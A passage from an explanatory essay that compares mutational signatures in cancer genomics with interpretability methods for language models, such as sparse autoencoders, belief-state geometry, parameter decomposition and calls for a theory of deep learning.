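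Simulated sunlight reproduced the signature from skin cancers with a similarity of 0.94. Aristolochic acid, a plant toxin linked to cancers of the urinary tract, reproduced the signature from those tumours with a similarity of 0.99. The review *Mutational spectra and mutational signatures* also reports that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, closely reproduced the smoking signature. This is strong evidence because the researchers chose the exposure, and an algorithm had already extracted the matching pattern from patients' tumours.

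But a match does not always identify a unique cause. Dibenzo[a,l]pyrene is chemically unrelated to aristolochic acid but left a similar signature, because both attach to the DNA base adenine. Some agents also left more than one signature, since cells can repair the same damage in different ways. Signatures therefore reflect both damage and repair, and do not correspond one-to-one with causes.

Biologists have also explained signatures whose causes were unknown when the algorithm found them. One example is SBS30 in the COSMIC catalogue, which experimenters later reproduced in human cells by disabling NTHL1, a DNA repair gene. This kind of case supports the modest thesis because the algorithm found the pattern first and biologists then explained it through an intervention.

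Many mutational signatures still have no known cause. The share was nearly a third in July 2020, according to *Characteristics of mutational signatures of unknown etiology* (Hu, Xu and De, 2020), and it can be higher in a single type of cancer. Díaz-Gay and colleagues found 15 catalogued substitution signatures in bowel tumours in 2025, of which eight had no known cause. They also found four signatures that were not in the catalogue, and those had no known cause either. They counted SBS5 as explained because it is "clock-like", meaning that it accumulates steadily with age, but this doesn't identify the process that produces it, and COSMIC still lists its cause as unknown.

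The explained signatures are a biased sample. Hu and colleagues note that a signature is easier to find and interpret if its cause produces many mutations, of a few distinctive types, in a recognisable group of patients. Smoking and sunlight meet all these conditions, while a weak process that acts in everyone meets none of them, however important it may be.

### A toxin from gut bacteria

Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make colibactin, a toxin that damages DNA. Laboratory-grown human gut tissue exposed to these bacteria acquires a distinctive pattern of mutations, and the same pattern appears in some bowel tumours. The pattern has two parts, SBS88 for substitutions and ID18 for small insertions and deletions. According to COSMIC, this was the first mutational signature linked to the microbes that live in the body.

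Díaz-Gay and colleagues used these signatures to investigate why bowel cancer has become more common in people under 50. They sequenced 981 tumours from 11 countries and focused on 802 with normal DNA repair. The colibactin signatures appeared in 21% of these, and were 3.3 times as common in patients diagnosed before 40 as in those diagnosed after 70. The mutations occurred early in the tumours' development. In tumours with the signatures, ID18 accounted for about a quarter of the insertions and deletions that damaged APC, a gene whose loss is often the first step towards bowel cancer.

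A plausible mechanism is that bacteria damage APC in childhood, which puts the person decades ahead in developing cancer. Díaz-Gay and colleagues did not claim to have proved this, but proposed testing it by comparing healthy bowel tissue from young patients with tissue from people of the same age without cancer. If colibactin causes the disease, the patients' tissue should contain more colibactin mutations.

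Hiatt, Peterson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Colibactin-associated mutations in the human colon appear to reflect anatomy*. They sequenced 125 crypts, the tiny pits that line the bowel, from 21 people without cancer, ten of whom had polyps. They added published data on healthy crypts from 15 people with bowel cancer. Crypts from the rectum had the most colibactin mutations, but the number was about the same in people with no polyps, with polyps and with cancer. They conclude that colibactin causes these mutations early in life and that the mutations do not lead to cancer.

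They also suggest why the signatures could seem more common in the young. Suppose everyone acquires 200 colibactin mutations per crypt in childhood and then about 24 other mutations a year, roughly the rate they measured. Colibactin would account for 19% of the total at age 35 but only 10% at 75, even though the number of colibactin mutations had not changed. Díaz-Gay and colleagues also counted the tumours in which they detected the signatures, rather than relying only on percentages. But an algorithm can miss a signature that makes up a small share of the mutations, so the same effect might have reduced their count in older patients.

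The new study does not settle the question, because it was small and did not match young patients with healthy people of the same age. Its argument from anatomy is also incomplete, because Díaz-Gay and colleagues had allowed for the tumour's position in the bowel and still found the link with age. Biologists therefore have good evidence of what causes this signature but not of whether the same process causes cancer. Similarly, interpretability researchers may know what activates a latent but not what part it plays in the model's behaviour.

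### How far does the comparison with SAEs go?

Biologists have good reason, independent of the algorithm's results, to expect M ≈ SA to hold and to rule out negative numbers. If sunlight causes 1,000 mutations in a cell and ageing causes another 500, the cell has 1,500, and its list of 96 counts is the sum of the lists for sunlight and ageing. The numbers can't be negative because a process can't cause fewer than zero mutations.

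The assumption can still fail. Omichessan and colleagues warn that processes may interfere with one another, especially when they involve DNA repair. For example, Hu and colleagues describe tumours that have lost both mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors, and the proofreading ability of the enzyme that copies DNA. These tumours show a signature that differs from those of the two separate faults. Biologists recognised this as an exception because they knew both faults and could see what each did separately.

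The linear representation hypothesis is less well supported. Most language models add each layer's output to a running total, so their activations are sums. But the terms need not be features with one meaning each, and a model can instead arrange a concept in a circle, as with the days of the week. The assumption of sparsity has even less support. Training an SAE to use few active latents relies on a guess about how models store information, and in the example of the two tumours, favouring sparsity selects the wrong dictionary.

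Signatures also have causes that exist outside the data. Kucab and colleagues could expose cells to aristolochic acid without using the signature catalogue or knowing what pattern of mutations the chemical leaves. By contrast, a researcher who strengthens a latent in a language model intervenes with the same direction whose meaning is in doubt, so a latent that mixes two features can still pass the test.

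Interpretability researchers can intervene much faster and more precisely than biologists can. Biologists cannot remove one process from a tumour's past to see whether the cancer would still have developed, so they compare groups of patients, as in the dispute over colibactin. Kucab and colleagues had to sequence 324 genomes to test 79 agents once. However, the catalogue of substitution signatures has fewer than 200 entries, and specialists have argued over individual ones for years. Even with fast experiments, researchers cannot give 34 million latents that kind of scrutiny.

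Researchers can also combine the two kinds of experiment. Fine-tuning a model on known data resembles exposing cells to a known chemical, because researchers choose the cause without relying on the latents. OpenAI's researchers did both with the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o. Training the model on bad advice made the latent more active, and changing the latent directly, which nobody can do with a mutational signature, showed how it could affect the model's behavior. But they did not establish that the latent was a single feature.

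## Does interpretability do better when it starts from a theory?

Even before any algorithm separated mutations into signatures, biologists had good reason to expect that mutations from different causes would add up. Interpretability researchers seldom know that much about a language model in advance, so some are looking for a theory that predicts what structure a network should contain. They can then check whether the network contains it. The best-known attempt predicted that the structure would be a fractal.

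### A shape predicted in advance

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) takes its prediction from computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible.

Suppose a hidden machine repeats three steps. It writes a 0, then a 1, then either digit at random. An observer who sees only the digits has to work out which step comes next. At first, each step has a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 0, it can't have come from the step that always writes a 1, and it is twice as likely to have come from the step that always writes a 0 as from the random step. So the observer should believe that the step that always writes a 1 comes next with probability 2/3, and that the cycle starts again with probability 1/3.

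After seeing "01", the observer knows that the random step comes next. After "10", the machine is equally likely to be at the 0 step or the 1 step. In both cases the next digit has an even chance of being a 0. But the digit after that is certain to be a 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 chance of being a 0 in the second. A network that treated the two cases as the same would lose information it needs one digit later, so even training only on next-token prediction favors distinguishing them.

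The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. This machine produces only seven points. Another process, Mess3, has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C. Each state favours one letter but can produce any of them, so the observer never becomes certain, and the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

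Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on letters from Mess3. They calculated the correct belief b for each input and looked for a linear map from the network's activation a, a list of 64 numbers:

b ≈ Wa + c

The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce a fractal from arbitrary data.

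However, Mess3 has a weakness as a test. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a linear map converts its beliefs into its next-letter probabilities and back. A network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that writes two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between beliefs closely matched the distances in the network (R² = 0.95), while the distances between next-digit predictions did not (R² = 0.31). The whole arrangement appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

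The theory did not predict all of the experimental results. It specifies which beliefs a perfect predictor must distinguish, but does not imply that a linear map can recover them. One hand-built transformer predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The experiments also do not show how the network updates its beliefs, although *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm that attention layers could use.

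### Towards real language models

The theory also makes it possible to test two specific alternatives against each other. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), five hidden machines jointly determined each token. Tracking the machines separately takes two numbers each, or 10 in total, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The trained network ended up using about 10 dimensions. When the machines were not fully independent, networks still learned to represent them separately first, even though this predicted less well, and added dimensions later. This may help explain why networks have separable parts, as SAE users assume they do. But each part here takes two dimensions, so a single SAE latent could not represent it.

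Balcells and colleagues tested six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of which they had designed so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. Linear maps recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. Replacing one belief with another in the activations moved the model's predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting an unrelated belief did not. This is strong evidence that real models can track beliefs, but the researchers chose processes that the models predict well, and the letter sequences are not much like language.

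In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one model write ordinary prose while steering it with one of eight SAE latents at a time. The latents formed a ring, and each switch went to one of the two neighbouring latents at random. A small model trained on this text tracked which latent was active, with an R² of 0.49 against the best possible guesses. A second model, trained on text in which the steering could switch to any of the other seven latents, reached 0.41 on the same test. Most of the first model's score therefore came from recognising each latent's effect on the text, and only a little from learning which latents were neighbours.

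Nobody has planted a known structure in ordinary text, so researchers have no correct beliefs to compare with the activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used the theory to choose what shape to look for and an SAE to find candidates. Levinson grouped latents of the open model Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In five groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single latent, at least on some of the text. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Steering experiments supported only one of the five, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person. One of the random groups scored nearly as well in those experiments. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

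Scaling up further will be difficult. Nobody can write down the process that generates English. Shai and colleagues expect that process to have far more states than a model has dimensions, so the model would have to compress its beliefs in ways the theory does not yet predict. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which studies curved belief surfaces in language models, is limited to numerical tasks because continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

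### Explanations that came afterwards

In other cases researchers found a structure first and used existing mathematics to explain it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12. They noticed regular waves in its weights and activations, and worked out that the model was using trigonometry to do the arithmetic.

On an ordinary clock, the method represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πa/12. The network combines these values using the identity

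cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and scores each possible answer c by cos(2π(a + b − c)/12). For 9 plus 5, the score is 1 when c is 2, because 14 − 2 is a full turn of the clock, and lower for every other hour. With 113 hours, neighbouring answers would score almost the same, so the network adds up the scores from waves of several frequencies. Removing those frequencies ruined its performance, while removing the others did no harm. Nobody had guessed this algorithm beforehand, as the modest thesis requires, but the researchers could not have recognised it without knowing trigonometry.

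In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles in language models using SAEs. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. One group gave the days of the week in order around a circle. Changing the position of a model's activations on such a circle changed its answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. No single latent represents the circle, but the team found it by grouping latents, without a theory that predicted circles.

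*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) later explained why models represent the months in a circle. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Suppose a model gives months i and j a similarity of cos(2π(i − j)/12). Placing month i at the point (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)) produces exactly these similarities, and those twelve points lie on a circle. Any pattern that depends only on the gap between months is a sum of cosine waves like this one, and the slowest wave, which makes the circle, tends to be the largest.

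The theory also made predictions beyond the circle. Karkada and colleagues derived the size of the faster waves and found the expected curves in simple word models and large language models. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the idea to musical chords and to a sphere on which language models represent objects in the night sky, although other researchers had already discovered the sphere.

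*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) combines latents and geometry most closely. This Anthropic study examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text of a fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters are already on the line and whether the next word will fit. An attribution graph showed latents for the current position in the line. There were ten in all, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlapped. When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space, and the latents marked points along it.

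The curve makes the computation much easier to describe. Another curve represents the width of the line, and an attention head rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other when the text is a few characters short of the edge. Several heads do this at different distances, and their combined output gives a good estimate of the space left. The model then represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. To test this, the researchers replaced the activation for one character count with the average for another, and the model changed its decision about breaking the line.

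The researchers first studied the task with probes and interventions, without looking at the graph, and made little progress. They later realised they had been training probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. They used the latents to identify which quantities to study, and then used geometry to describe many small interactions between latents as a few rotations. But they warn that this takes a lot of researchers' time and is much harder for concepts that, unlike a character count, have no obvious scale.

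### Taking apart the weights

Another group of researchers keeps the search unsupervised but starts from a different idea of what a model's parts are. Their approach, parameter decomposition, splits up the weights, the learned numbers that carry out a model's computation, whereas an SAE splits up activations, which are the results of that computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach on toy networks, and a second method made it easier to scale later that year. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a third version to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters.

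Each set of weights is a table W that turns one list of numbers into another. The method approximates it as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece adds the direction u to the output in proportion to how well the incoming activation lines up with the direction v. Training optimizes the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces must also leave the model's output unchanged.

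That last condition excludes a trivial answer, in which someone invents a separate set of weights for every text in the training data and declares that each text needs only its own set. This would reproduce every output without explaining anything. It fails the test because the other sets interfere and spoil the output if some of them are left on. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

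The method produced about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 were needed on an average token. Many have recognisable functions, such as responding to "it" and "there" when a verb like "is" may follow. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to four times as many pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders given more latents kept using more. This is a promising answer to the problem of latents splitting as an SAE grows.

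The decomposition is still far from a full explanation of the model. With only the needed pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after roughly a tenth of its training. If the adversary searches for longer than usual, it can wreck the model's output by removing supposedly unneeded pieces. The researchers also edited one piece by hand to make the model end emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better, and the researchers had picked a favourable case.

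Bushnaq and colleagues argue that their method assumes less than SAEs do, because the pieces always form a network of the same type as the original. But it still assumes that networks have separable mechanisms, that each input needs only a few of them, and that a mechanism is built from simple pieces. The first version also often needed extensive tuning to find the correct solution in toy networks. Researchers could tell when it had succeeded because they already knew that solution, but they don't know the correct solution for a language model.

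### The call for a theory of deep learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more ambitious plan. It argues that a mathematical theory of how networks learn, which it calls "learning mechanics", is already emerging. The theory would start from a network's design, data and training rule, and predict broad properties of the trained network, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule.

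Some of this theory already works. Engineers used to search for a new learning rate, the size of each training step, whenever they made a network wider. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings with the network's width so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same. Engineers can now find that rate on a small model and use it on a large one. This theory predicts something about training, but it doesn't explain what the network has learned.

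Simon and colleagues think interpretability is still largely qualitative and relies more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. They list four assumptions that researchers in the field often leave unstated: that features are directions, that mechanisms sit in particular parts of the network, that few mechanisms matter on any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of learning could show when each assumption holds and when it fails. It could also explain why training produces a mechanism. They compare such a theory to evolution in biology, which explains structures that anatomists can only describe.

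Simon and colleagues think interpretability can help theorists in return. Much of the older theory relied on highly simplified data, while interpretability researchers have found specific structures in real models for theory to explain. The waves in clock arithmetic and the circle of months have already prompted new mathematics. Simon and colleagues do not expect theory to replace this work, because learning mechanics is too low-level to deal with meaning by itself. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among the field's open problems, so theorists cannot yet tell users of SAEs exactly what to look for.

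### The case against starting with theory

The most precise predictions are about tiny or artificial systems. The network with the fractal had four layers and a three-letter alphabet, and Simon and colleagues admit that the objects theorists understand are very primitive compared with large language models. They argue that major sciences usually take decades to develop and that partial theories are useful in the meantime, but someone who has to decide this year whether a model is safe cannot wait that long.

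Theories have rarely predicted a discovery before it was made. They did predict the fractal and the 10 dimensions, and the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues predicted the return of lost latents, but the circles of weekdays and months were explained only after they were found. Even a successful theory may leave an important question unanswered. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory of optimal prediction does not specify how a network will handle sequences unlike those in its training data, which is often what people most want to know.

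A theory can also lead researchers to see what they expect, as it did for the geneticists who spent years on candidate genes for depression. In the study of line breaks, a linear probe predicted the number of characters with an R² of 0.985. Someone with a theory that models store numbers along a straight line would have taken this as confirmation and might never have found the curve. Balcells and colleagues warn more generally that linear regression can seem to find structure that the activations do not contain.

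Jerpelea nearly made this mistake. The theory suggested that the model might arrange the eight planted states in a ring, and a plot of their average activations showed a ring in the right order. But neighbouring states also followed each other in the text, so the model's memory of the previous state could have produced the same ring. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change of state, the clear ring disappeared, but a weaker one remained in other dimensions, where the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders.

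Jerpelea could run that check because the theory specified one of 2,520 possible orders. Predicting 10 dimensions instead of 242 is similarly risky, since results from the network could easily have contradicted it.
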